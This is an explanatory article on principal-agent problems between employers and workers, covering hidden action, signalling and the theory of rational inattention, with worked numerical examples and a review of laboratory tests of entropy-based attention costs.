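# Rational inattention and information asymmetry between principals and agents

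## Principals, agents and what one side does not know

In economics, a principal is a party who hires, pays, promotes or judges another party, called the agent. Examples include an employer and a worker, a landlord and a sharecropper, and a firm's shareholders and its manager. The agent nearly always knows things that the principal does not, such as how hard the agent worked. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and since the 1970s they have built a large theory of the contracts, wages and credentials that result from it. Rational inattention, a theory begun by Christopher Sims, holds that people choose what to learn because their attention is limited, so a principal may lack some information because they chose not to find it out.

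Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), defined an agent broadly as anyone who acts for, or on behalf of, a principal in some domain of decisions. Under that definition, nearly every contract involves some agency. For most purposes, it is enough to consider an employer who owns a workshop and hires one worker to keep its machines running. The employer offers terms, which the worker accepts only if they are at least as good as the next-best job. The worker then does the work, more or less carefully. A machine runs for a while and breaks down, and the employer earns money for as long as it runs.

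### Hidden action and hidden type

The employer does not see most of what the worker does. The worker can take off the casing and check every bearing, or just oil the parts within reach, and the machine will probably run that evening either way. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, proposed the term "hidden action" for this and gave effort as the typical case. The agent dislikes effort, and the principal values it because it makes a good result more likely.

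The employer also does not see how good the worker is. Some people can hear a failing bearing from across a room, and others never learn to. A lasting trait like this, which the principal cares about and cannot observe directly, is the agent's type. (Arrow's own label for the wider class is hidden information, which also covers passing facts that an agent has picked up and the principal has not.)

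Workers choose their effort after they are hired, so the employer can influence it through the terms of pay. Their ability exists before hiring and stays hidden for some time afterwards. Spence (1973) pointed out in *Job Market Signaling* that hiring someone is in effect buying a lottery ticket, because a job may take time to learn and a contract may rule out renegotiation for a period.

It also matters whether the agent knows their own type. In the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) calls the problem moral hazard if the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see effort. It is adverse selection if the worker knows their own ability from the start and the employer does not, and signalling if that worker can also acquire credentials before the two sides agree on a contract. In other models, including those of career concerns, the worker initially knows no more about their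 own ability than the employer does.

In practice the employer faces both problems at once, and luck also affects the results. A machine may break down early because the worker was lazy or unskilled or because a casting was bad, and the employer cannot tell which from one breakdown.

### How a principal updates a belief

An employer who cannot see a worker's ability can still hold a belief about it, called the prior, and revise that belief into a posterior as evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a type, given some evidence, is the prior probability of that type times the probability of seeing the evidence from that type, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

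Suppose half of all applicants are able. The employer gives each one a trial repair, which able workers finish in time 80% of the time and less able workers 40% of the time. An applicant finishes in time. The probability that this applicant is able is now

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the applicant had failed, the same calculation would give 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. Six applicants in ten pass and four in ten fail, so the average posterior is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the intuition that someone who expects the evidence to move their belief in a particular direction should already have moved it.

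A prior belief can outweigh strong evidence. In one of Liang's examples, 1% of people have a medical condition, and a test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A positive result is 19 times as likely for a person with the condition, but someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it. Similarly, an employer who is already nearly sure about a worker will rarely see a single result strong enough to change a decision.

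The employer's beliefs affect what workers do, and what workers do provides the evidence for those beliefs. Economists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour and people's beliefs fit the evidence that the behaviour produces. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In one of Rasmusen's models, the employer can pay only a flat wage, whatever happens to the machines, so a worker who cares only about money and ease will make no effort. The employer foresees this and offers nothing, and both sides lose a bargain that would have suited them.

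### Why unseen effort leads to pay for results

The obvious fix is to base pay on something that effort affects and the employer can see. In Rasmusen's numerical example, when the employer sees effort directly, the best arrangement gives output of about 57, a wage of about 37 and a profit of about 20. The employer does just as well seeing only output, provided luck does not affect it. Output of 57 then proves that the worker made the right effort, so the employer pays 37 for it and nothing for any less.

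The machine may fail early even after careful work, so a worker whose pay depends on its running time bears a risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. If the worker did not mind risk, the employer could hand over all the proceeds in return for a fixed fee, as a landlord does with a tenant on a fixed rent, and the worker would have every reason to take care. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring the worker's actions brings no gain in this case. Most workers do mind risk, though, so the employer has to trade off incentives against insurance.

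Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best trade-off between sharing risk and motivating effort, and illustrated it with a machine repairer. The time until the machine breaks down is random, and the repairer's effort sets its average. If the employer could see effort, the repairer would get a flat 1/4 and put in effort of 1. When the employer sees only the running time $x$, the best contract pays $(1/4 + x/2)^2$. The repairer gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and 1 if it runs for three times the average. The repairer still puts in effort of only 1/2. Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare, which holds fixed the weight on the repairer's interests, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

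In this model, the employer can work out from the contract exactly how much effort a rational repairer will make, and so knows that an early breakdown is simply bad luck. The employer still cuts the pay when one happens, because a promise to overlook early breakdowns would remove the repairer's reason for making the effort.

In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) reported that output per worker rose by 44% when Safelite, a company that fits car windshields, moved from hourly wages to payment per piece. In a 1996 draft with the same title and a lower estimate of the gain, Lazear (1996) attributed more than half of the gain to the average worker producing more. The rest came from the firm keeping and hiring better workers, so a pay scheme aimed at effort also changed which types worked there. This is good evidence that people respond to pay for a visible result, but weaker evidence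 about hidden action, because windshields are easy to count and Lazear's model assumes that the firm can observe output.

### Why unseen ability leads to signalling

Pay for results does not help an employer choose between two applicants today. Either can claim to be able, so the claim does not tell them apart. An able applicant needs something visible that would be too costly for a less able applicant to copy. Spence's example is education. Suppose the less able half of applicants will each produce 1 for the employer and the able half 2, whatever their education. Counting time and effort as well as money, $y$ units of education cost a less able person $y$ and an able person $y/2$.

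Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is able and that anyone with less is not, and pays them 2 and 1 respectively. Nobody has a reason to get any amount other than 0 or 1.5. A less able person who gets 1.5 units nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get with no education. An able person nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So the able get educated and the others do not. This is an equilibrium, because the employer's belief leads people to make choices that confirm it when the employer later sees how they perform. The same holds for any cut-off between 1 and 2.

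Some of these equilibria are wasteful. A cut-off of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and costs the able much more. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, which both groups in this example would prefer. The able do gain from signalling when they are scarce. If only one applicant in ten were able, the average wage would be 1.1, less than the 1.25 that an able person keeps after paying for education.

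There are also equilibria in which the credential carries no information. If the employer believes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is less able and that everyone else is average, then everyone gets 0.4 units and earns 1.5. The requirement persists because nobody applies without meeting it, so the employer never sees evidence against the belief behind it.

### What the classical models take for granted

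All of these models fix what the principal can and cannot observe. Spence's employer observes every applicant's education without error or cost, and Holmstrom's employer knows exactly how long the machine ran. Neither can observe ability or effort directly at any price.

Holmstrom asked what extra information would be worth if the employer already had it. He found that any signal that carries information about effort beyond what the result already shows can make both sides better off, however noisy the signal is. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part that the repairer does not look after. If the employer learns which part failed, the best contract pays the repairer more for the same running time when the other part failed. Even the most casual supervision is useful in this sense. But Holmstrom assumed that the employer gets the signal and writes it into the contract for free.

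If that condition held, contracts ought to be full of detail. Holmstrom thought that many of them are, and pointed to the provisions for strikes, accidents and natural disasters in agreements between firms. Arrow, looking at a wider range of cases, was more struck by how simple the arrangements are. Sharecropping terms are much the same from farm to farm, even though the land and the weather differ, and doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. His explanation was partly about cost: someone has to write a complicated contract, understand it, and check which of its terms apply. Arrow's doubts seem to carry more weight for employment in particular, since Holmstrom himself noted that labour contracts inside firms rarely mention monitoring information. (He thought that firms use the information all the same, and that concern for their reputation keeps them honest about it.)

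Early writers on agency knew that what a principal can observe is not really fixed. Ross remarked that monitoring an agent might be feasible but not economically viable. Holmstrom suggested that an employer could save money by investigating only after a bad result, or by checking at random, and Lazear listed low monitoring costs among the reasons a firm might keep hourly wages. But in their models the employer does not choose how much to monitor. An employer with a shelf of inspection logs, a supervisor who could watch the repairs and forty applications to read by Friday does have that choice. What changes if the principal could look, but looking takes time or money?

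## Attention as a cost: the theory of rational inattention

An employer could read every inspection log, but that would take time they could spend on something else. In 1971, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and people have to decide what to attend to. Economists who study rational inattention assign a cost to attention so they can work out how much a sensible person would look at and what they would ignore.

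Christopher Sims developed the theory to explain why prices and spending respond slowly and smoothly to outside events, even though the behaviour of any one firm or household also has a lot of apparent randomness in it. Economists had explained the slowness by assuming that changing a price costs money or that news arrives late, but they needed elaborate versions of these assumptions to match the data. In a 1998 paper, *Stickiness*, Sims argued that people cannot attend to all the information that reaches them. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) formalised this by letting a person's actions depend on events only through a communication channel of limited capacity, measured in the same way as a modem's.

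Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, stressed that people choose the nature of their uncertainty as well as the amount. Earlier papers by others had mostly assumed that uncertainty was bell-shaped, and Sims objected that its shape should follow from what the person stands to lose. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, give the example of a bank balance. Someone who pays a fee whenever the account is overdrawn would do well to know a negative balance precisely and a positive one only roughly.

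Sims also distinguished information that is free to anyone who will process it from information that someone has to produce. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see if it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers, answering any of them removes the same amount of uncertainty, but the three costs have nothing to do with that amount. So the theory is a better fit for an employer who already has logs and CVs to read than for one who can learn about a worker only through a six-month trial.

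### Putting a price on attention

Sims took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The entropy of a belief that gives probability $p_k$ to each possibility $k$ is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, for someone who thinks an applicant is equally likely to be good or bad, and about 0.33 for someone who is 90% sure which it is. With eight equally likely possibilities it is ln 8, three times as much as with two. Identifying the right one also takes three yes-or-no questions instead of one.

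Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from learning something. In the trial repair described earlier, the employer's belief about the worker's ability starts at one half and moves to two thirds after a pass or one quarter after a failure. Entropy is 0.693 before the trial. It falls to 0.637 after a pass, which happens six times in ten, and to 0.562 after a failure, for an average of 0.607. The mutual information between the trial and the worker's ability is therefore 0.086, about an eighth of the 0.693 needed for certainty.

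A rationally inattentive person chooses how an action $a$ will depend on the unknown state of the world $x$, and solves

$$\max \; E[u(a,x)] - \lambda\, I(a;x),$$

where $u$ is the payoff, $I$ is mutual information and λ is the price of attention. The person may learn anything, in any form and as precisely as they like, as long as their posteriors average to their prior. The cost term involves the action because telling apart two reports that lead to the same decision would waste attention. An employer who will either hire or reject needs a signal with only two values, in effect "probably worth hiring" and "probably not".

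### A hiring decision

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for a choice among separate options. The best strategy picks option $i$ in state $x$ with probability

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{P_i \, e^{u(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j \, e^{u(j,x)/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i$ is the overall probability of choosing $i$, averaged over all states. If the options all look alike beforehand, the $P_i$ are equal and cancel. What remains is the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe choices that contain some randomness.

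Suppose a good hire is worth 1 to the employer, a bad hire is worth −1 and a rejection is worth 0. Half of all applicants are good, and λ is 0.5. Hiring and rejecting look equally attractive beforehand, so each has an overall probability of one half, and the employer hires a good applicant with probability

$$\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5} + 1} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} = 0.88.$$

The same formula with −1 in place of 1 gives a bad applicant a 0.12 chance of being hired. The employer earns 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.38 before subtracting the cost of attention. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37, so the mutual information is 0.33, which costs 0.16 and leaves a net payoff of 0.22. Deciding without looking would give 0. Finding out for certain whether the applicant is good would give 0.5 at a cost of 0.35, or 0.15 net. The employer does best by looking fairly carefully and making a mistake about one time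 in eight.

Other values of λ, with the same payoffs and the same prior of one half, give the following.

| λ | Good applicants hired | Attention cost | Net payoff | Employer looks if the prior is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 and 0.62 |

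Total spending on attention is low both when the unit cost of attention is very low and when it is very high. An outsider who sees only that an employer spends little on screening therefore can't tell which case applies.

### When the employer does not look

The last column of the table comes from a property of the formula that is easier to see in terms of beliefs. Let $q$ be the share of good applicants among those the employer hires, and $r$ the share among those the employer rejects. At λ = 0.5, Bayes' rule and the formula together require good applicants to be 7.39 times as common among the hired as among the rejected, and bad applicants to be 7.39 times as common among the rejected as among the hired:

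$$q = 7.39\,r, \qquad 1 - r = 7.39\,(1 - q).$$

The only solution is $q$ = 0.88 and $r$ = 0.12. The prior does not appear in either equation, so an employer whose prior is 0.6 and one whose prior is 0.3 will both investigate until they are 88% sure that an applicant is good or 88% sure that the applicant is bad.

But posteriors have to average to the prior, and no mixture of 0.88 and 0.12 averages to 0.95 or 0.05. The employer therefore hires without looking if the prior is above 0.88 and rejects without looking if it is below 0.12, and these two ranges form the no-look region. At a prior of 0.9, for example, hiring everyone unseen is worth 0.8. Certainty would raise that to 0.9 but cost 0.16, and no partial look is worth its cost either. For any λ, the employer looks only if the prior is between $1/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$ and $e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$.

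Between the edges, the prior still affects who gets hired. Suppose 70% of the applicants in a pool are good. For the posteriors to average to 0.7, the employer must hire 76% of the pool. By the formula, the employer then hires 96% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones. In a pool where only 30% are good, the employer hires 70% of the good applicants and 4% of the bad ones. Matějka and McKay describe this effect as a bias that the person adds to the payoff of each option, equal to λ times the logarithm of $P_i$. With the 70% pool, the difference between the biases for hiring and rejecting makes the employer behave as if every applicant were worth an extra 0.58.

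This bias depends on the whole set of options, so the theory makes some predictions that the ordinary logit formula does not. Matějka and McKay discuss an old objection to that formula by the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose someone takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the bus company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The ordinary formula then gives each of the three options a one-third share, so train travel falls even though the new bus is no different in any way that matters to the traveller. A rationally inattentive traveller has no reason to tell the buses apart and still takes the train half the time. Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. If the new option is very good in some states and very bad in others, it becomes worth finding out which state holds, and the person may then discover that one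 of the old options is the best choice.

The overall probabilities $P_i$ usually have no closed-form solution. Matějka and McKay's results cover only a finite list of options. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, extended them to any set of options, such as a continuous range of wages, using methods from the mathematics of matching one probability distribution to another. This extension justifies treating a choice from a continuous range as a choice from a fine grid.

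### Estimating instead of deciding

A principal often needs an estimate rather than a yes or no, for instance to set a salary close to what a worker is worth. Suppose the loss from a wrong estimate is $r$ times the squared error, where $r$ measures the stakes, and the employer's prior belief about the worker's ability is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance σ². The best signal is then the true ability plus Gaussian noise, and the employer chooses how much noise to tolerate.

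The employer's estimate is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the signal. The weight on the signal is the attention weight, ξ, which runs from 0 to 1. Paying more attention shrinks the employer's remaining variance to $(1-\xi)\sigma^2$, and so reduces the expected loss to $r(1-\xi)\sigma^2$. The entropy of a Gaussian belief is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so this costs $\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\xi}$. Minimising the sum of the two gives

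$$\xi = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2r\sigma^2}\right).$$

With λ = 0.5, $r$ = 1 and a new worker whose ability has a prior variance of 1, the attention weight is 0.75, so a worker who is one point better than average will look 0.75 points better on average. If the stakes double, the weight rises to 0.875. At the original stakes, the weight is 0 for a long-serving worker whose ability has a prior variance of only 0.25, and the employer's belief does not change. As in the hiring example, the employer looks only if the prior variance is above λ/(2$r$), which is 0.25 at the original stakes, and stops once the variance falls to that level.

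Sims wanted this under-reaction to explain the macroeconomic puzzle. When the quantity being estimated drifts over time, the response is late as well as weak, because the estimate keeps relying on old beliefs. Maćkowiak and colleagues also describe a manager who has to track the firm's own costs and the state of the whole economy separately. The formula gives each its own attention weight. The firm's own conditions usually vary more, so the manager's prices respond quickly to those and slowly to the economy.

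### Other ways to model limited information

Many older models give people noisy information but fix the noise in advance. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, a person receives a signal of given quality and uses it as well as possible. Suppose an employer has a test that is right 88% of the time under all conditions. With a prior of one half, this employer behaves exactly like the rationally inattentive one. But if the prior rises to 0.7, the employer with the fixed test believes that someone who passes is 94% likely to be good and someone who fails is 24% likely to be. The rationally inattentive employer instead changes what they look at, and their beliefs after investigating are still 88% and 12%. The fixed test also does not become more accurate when the stakes rise.

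In another family of models, the person pays a flat fee and learns everything. In Townsend's 1979 model of lending, the classic case, one party reports how a venture went and the other can pay a fixed cost to verify the report. A flat fee also produces a no-look region. If the employer in the hiring example could learn an applicant's type for 0.2, the employer would pay only when the prior was between 0.2 and 0.8. However, this employer never makes a mistake after looking. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that a fee is the better model in some cases, and repeat Sims's example of an oil prospector who can learn what is underground only by drilling a test well.

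Xavier Gabaix's 2014 sparsity model is closer to rational inattention. In it, taking each factor into account has a cost, and people ignore factors that matter little. For a single Gaussian quantity, it gives nearly the same results as rational inattention, including complete inattention to small matters. With several quantities the results differ, because Gabaix's model starts from a given list of factors. An employer in his model who is comparing two candidates for one job would decide how closely to follow each candidate's quality, while a rationally inattentive employer could attend directly to the difference in quality.

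Sims's 2003 model differs slightly from the one used here because it gives people a fixed capacity for information that they cannot increase. For any single decision, the two models lead to the same kind of behaviour, with λ in Sims's model standing for the value of a little extra capacity. They differ when circumstances change, because people with a fixed capacity cannot increase their total attention when the stakes rise.

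### Objections to the entropy cost

Matějka and McKay justify making the cost of attention proportional to the fall in entropy by treating learning as a series of yes-or-no questions. If each question costs the same and the person asks the best possible ones, the expected number of questions is proportional to mutual information. Maćkowiak and colleagues add that the function is easy to work with and that most of its qualitative predictions, such as that people attend more closely when the stakes are higher, would hold for any reasonable cost function. They compare it to the Cobb–Douglas production function, a simple formula that economists use as a benchmark without believing that it describes every firm.

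The argument from questions is weaker than it sounds. In the hiring example, the employer's attention amounts to about half a yes-or-no question per applicant. Reaching 88% accuracy with that little attention requires questions that each cover several applicants, and it's hard to imagine anyone reading CVs that way.

The entropy cost also takes no account of how similar two possibilities are. It puts the same price on telling 49 red balls from 51 as on telling 10 from 90, if the prior probabilities are the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues concede that this fails when people have to look at the balls, and argue that it holds when they can ask someone who knows which colour is in the majority. By that reasoning the cost function suits an employer reading a well-organised summary better than a supervisor watching someone work. (The entropy cost also depends on the prior, which causes trouble when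 the thing observed is another person's choice.)

Another objection is that a person with too little attention to read the logs hardly has enough to solve an optimisation problem about which logs to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory only requires people to behave as if they had solved it. A personnel officer who goes through hundreds of CVs a day can work out once which lines matter, or learn this by trial and error, and then apply the answer each time. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory fits new, one-off decisions less well, such as those of a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin. Their reply seems fair to me for routine hiring and appraisal, but poor for a board that picks a chief executive once in ten years.

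People may also have wrong priors. The mathematics works just as well, but the mistake does more damage because a wrong prior also leads people to pay attention to the wrong things.

### Laboratory tests

Caplin and Dean (2014) showed in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* that the theory can be refuted even though the cost of attention is unobservable. They derived two conditions that any rationally inattentive person must satisfy, whatever their cost of attention. First, each option they choose must be the best one given how often the various states hold when they choose it. Second, they must not be able to raise their total pay by swapping the attention they gave to one problem with the attention they gave to another. Someone who is more careful over a $2 question than over an otherwise identical $30 question violates the second condition.

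They tested this on students at New York University. Each student saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and in effect had to say which colour was in the majority. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting. As the reward for a correct answer rose from $2 to $30, accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. Of the 46 students, 83% showed no significant violation of the second condition.

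In a second experiment, the students could take a safe $23 or an option that paid $21 in one state and $25 in the other. Caplin and Dean then added a third option, which paid up to $40 in the first state and as little as nothing in the second. When the second state held, the share choosing the $21-or-$25 option rose from 23% to 39%, as Matějka and McKay had predicted. Models with random tastes or signals of fixed quality can't produce this rise, because in them a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. A third experiment varied which pair of screens paid more to tell apart. Students distinguished 29 red balls from 31 correctly 77% of the time when $10 depended on it and 67% of the time when $1 did. For 69 balls against 71, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

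People do seem to give more attention to what rewards it more, but the much sharper predictions of the entropy cost do less well. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) used the same kind of screen with students at New York University and Columbia. In one experiment, 52 students earned between 5 and 95 points for each correct answer, where each point was a 1% chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Under the logit formula, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right practically every time for 95. The formula implies a λ of about 7 points at the lowest reward and about 86 at the highest, although λ should be the same at both.

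Part of this gap could come from averaging over students with different attention costs, which makes the group respond more slowly than any one member. But Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy across pairs of reward levels, and it rose significantly too slowly in 66 of 221 comparisons and too quickly in only 8. An earlier experiment by Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had a similar result.

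Dean and Neligh tested the no-look region directly. They measured how sure 54 students became before choosing when the two states were equally likely, then raised the prior probability of one state to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. According to the theory, a student who had stopped investigating at 70% sure should not look once the prior reached 0.75, and should pick the favoured answer every time. About 30% of the students who should have stopped looking did so, while between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking always picked the favoured answer. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most students who should have stopped looking did not. The test is strict, however, because a student could fail it by glancing at an easy screen once in 50 rounds. The results fit better with the theory's other prediction, that students who keep looking should end up exactly as sure as before,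 as only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference.

The entropy cost failed most clearly in how it treats similar states. In a test with 23 students, the screen showed between 41 and 60 red balls, and the payoff depended only on whether there were more than 50. The entropy cost therefore implies the same error rate at 51 balls as at 60. Students made more mistakes near 50, and accuracy improved by about three percentage points for each ball further away. The published version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2023), still concludes that people adjust their attention to incentives but that costs proportional to mutual information do not fit the data.

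### Other cost functions

Two changes fix most of these problems. The first alters how the cost rises with the amount of information. Dean and Neligh tried raising mutual information to a power, and the reward experiment gave an exponent of about 4, so the cost is very low for a little attention and rises steeply as attention increases. They also tried replacing entropy with a more general function of beliefs, which fitted that experiment equally well. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed the second change, an extra cost for telling neighbouring states apart, such as 50 balls from 51. In the similarity experiment, models with this extra cost best described 73% of the students, and the plain entropy cost best described 17%. Combining the more general function with the extra cost gave the best fit to the two experiments together.

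There are also theoretical reasons to expect such costs. Hébert and Woodford, and separately Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack, have derived attention costs from a process in which someone collects evidence bit by bit and stops when they have enough. This process probably describes a supervisor watching a repair better than a list of perfectly chosen questions does.

The choice between these functions affects when the employer in the hiring example investigates. Under the more general function of beliefs, the employer still investigates until reaching one of two fixed posteriors, so there is still a no-look region, but with different edges. If the cost is mutual information raised to a power greater than one, the region disappears, because the first small amount of attention has almost no cost. The employer then always investigates at least a little, even at a prior of 0.95. In the experiment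 that varied the prior, this version fitted 43% of students, more than any other. A small fixed cost, such as the effort of opening the file, would bring the no-look region back, and some people do behave as if they face one. In the reward experiment, 29% of students were best described as learning nothing about the screen.

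## When ignorance is chosen: endogenous information asymmetry

An employer in the no-look region hires or rejects an applicant without opening the file. As in the classical models, the applicant knows whether they are any good and the employer does not, but this employer could have found out. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, called a principal's inattention an "endogenous" source of information asymmetry, because the gap results from the principal's choice not to learn something available.

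The argument that such gaps matter has four premises. First, the information exists, and the principal could get it by reading a log or phoning a former employer. Second, getting it takes time, a supervisor's wages or the effort of concentrating. Third, the principal weighs these against the value of a better decision, and so studies some things and ignores others. Fourth, the agent foresees what the principal will ignore and acts accordingly.

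The first three premises are enough to create the gap. In the hiring example with λ at 0.5, an employer whose pool is 90% good hires everyone without looking at their files, which leaves an entropy of 0.33 about each new worker. With the same applicants and files but double the stakes, so that a good hire is worth 2 and a bad one −2, the employer looks until they are 98% sure either way, and the remaining entropy falls to 0.09.

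An employer who hires without reading applicants' files can be less uncertain about them than one who reads the files. At the original stakes, an employer who reads the files of an evenly mixed pool is left with an entropy of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for one who hires unseen from the better pool. Hiring unseen is easy to exploit because nothing in an individual applicant's file can change the decision.

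The fourth premise is the least secure. In an experiment by Spurlino (2022), people did a task that took real attention and then played a two-player trading game. Spurlino argued that people have limited ability to predict how well informed an opponent will be. In a workplace, though, agents may not need to predict this, because a repairer who hands in sloppy logs for a year and hears nothing learns that nobody reads them.

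### Three things an employer might not know

Not every gap in an employer's knowledge is endogenous. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a machine repairer was really concentrating while listening to a bearing. If no camera, log or witness could reveal this, the employer could not find out even if attention took less effort or the stakes were higher. This is hidden action in the classical sense, and the employer has to work around it, for instance by paying the repairer according to how long the machine runs.

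The employer also does not know how often each machine broke down last year. The logs on the shelf record this, but the employer has not read them. This ignorance is chosen, and it would shrink if the machines became more valuable or if someone condensed the logs to a single page.

The third is whether the log entries are true. The employer could open the casings and check, but this is worth the trouble only if repairers sometimes lie. Whether the employer will know therefore depends on the effort of checking, the stakes, and how repairers behave, which depends in turn on whether they expect a check. Making checks easier reduces the lying in this case but, as the audit example below shows, may not end it.

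Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, study information gaps that come from timing. Everyone in their model observes the truth exactly, but on different dates, and the truth keeps changing. Two managers might see a worker's output in different weeks and so make different forecasts, although neither decided to know less. Shrestha and colleagues also call this asymmetry endogenous, but it can arise without anyone choosing what to learn. In a version of the model where people do choose, they choose how often to observe rather than how precisely.

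### The overloaded superior

The idea that principals partly choose their ignorance, and that subordinates respond to it, predates the application of rational inattention to employers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overloaded superior keeps formal authority but approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling a proposal without understanding it might lead to something worse.

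In their model, a subordinate looks for a project and proposes one to a superior. The subordinate has probability $e$ of learning what the projects are worth, and the superior has probability $E$. Each chooses their own probability, and a higher one takes more effort. The superior picks their own favourite project if informed and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal.

Suppose each side's favourite is worth 1 to them, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.5 to the superior. Finding out costs the subordinate $e^2/2$ and the superior $cE^2/2$, where $c$ measures how busy the superior is. The best choices then satisfy

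$$e = 1 - E, \qquad cE = 1 - 0.5e.$$

With $c$ = 2, the superior is informed a third of the time and the subordinate two thirds of the time. If the superior gets busier and $c$ rises to 3, these figures become one fifth and four fifths. The superior's payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.46 because the subordinate now works harder to find a good project. But if their interests are further apart, so that the subordinate's favourite project is worth only 0.25 to the superior, the same rise in $c$ lowers the superior's payoff from 0.33 to 0.29.

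Aghion and Tirole concluded that a superior who chooses how many people to manage should always overload the firm somewhat, meaning that an extra subordinate would lose it money if the others' behaviour stayed the same. Overload helps because subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. A superior could try to get the same effect by promising to spend time on something else, such as golf, but Aghion and Tirole point out that nobody would believe the promise. Subordinates do believe that an overloaded superior has no time to interfere.

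In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior learns everything or nothing, whereas a rationally inattentive one can also learn a little. The larger difference from the cases that follow is that scrutiny discourages the subordinate, whose work is wasted if the superior overrules it. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with situations such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as bad behaviour and more checking reduces it. An unqualified person applying for a job is a case of the second kind.

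### Applicants who choose whether to apply

So far, the hiring example has taken the applicant pool as given. But people decide whether to apply, and they can take the employer's habits into account. With λ at 0.5 and the original stakes, an applicant's chances depend on the rest of the pool as follows.

| Share of good applicants in the pool | Chance that a good applicant gets the job | Chance that a bad applicant gets the job |
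|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0.88 or more | 1 | 1 |

A bad applicant gains more than a good one from being in a pool with more good applicants. When the share of good applicants rises from 50% to 85%, a good applicant's chance of being accepted rises by about an eighth, while a bad applicant's becomes six times as high.

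Suppose 70 qualified people will apply in any case, and many people who know they are unqualified are considering it. The job is worth 10 to anyone who gets it, and applying takes time and trouble worth 3. An unqualified person applies if their chance of getting the job is above 0.3.

If only the 70 good people apply, the employer hires them all unseen, so an unqualified person who applied would be certain to get the job. This holds for the first nine unqualified applicants, because the pool is still more than 88% good. With about 17, the employer screens applicants, but not closely, and each unqualified one still has a better than even chance of being hired. Unqualified people keep applying until there are about 30 of them. The pool is then 70% good, their chance of being hired is 0.3, and one more application would not be worthwhile. In general, unqualified people apply until their chance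 of being hired times the value of the job equals the cost of applying.

In this equilibrium, the employer hires 67 of the good applicants and 9 of the bad ones and spends 12 on attention, for a net payoff of about 46. Without the bad applicants it would have been 70. The bad applicants do not gain either. As a group they get nine jobs worth 10 each, and their 30 applications cost them 3 each, so they spend all of what they win. (If some found applying cheaper than others, those people would come out ahead.)

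Attracting more good candidates doesn't raise their share of the employer's pool either. If 140 good people applied instead of 70, about 60 unqualified people would join them, and the pool would again be 70% good. A better pool leads the employer to look less carefully, which attracts bad applicants until the pool is no better than before. This assumes there are enough unqualified people who could apply. If there were only five, all five would apply and get jobs.

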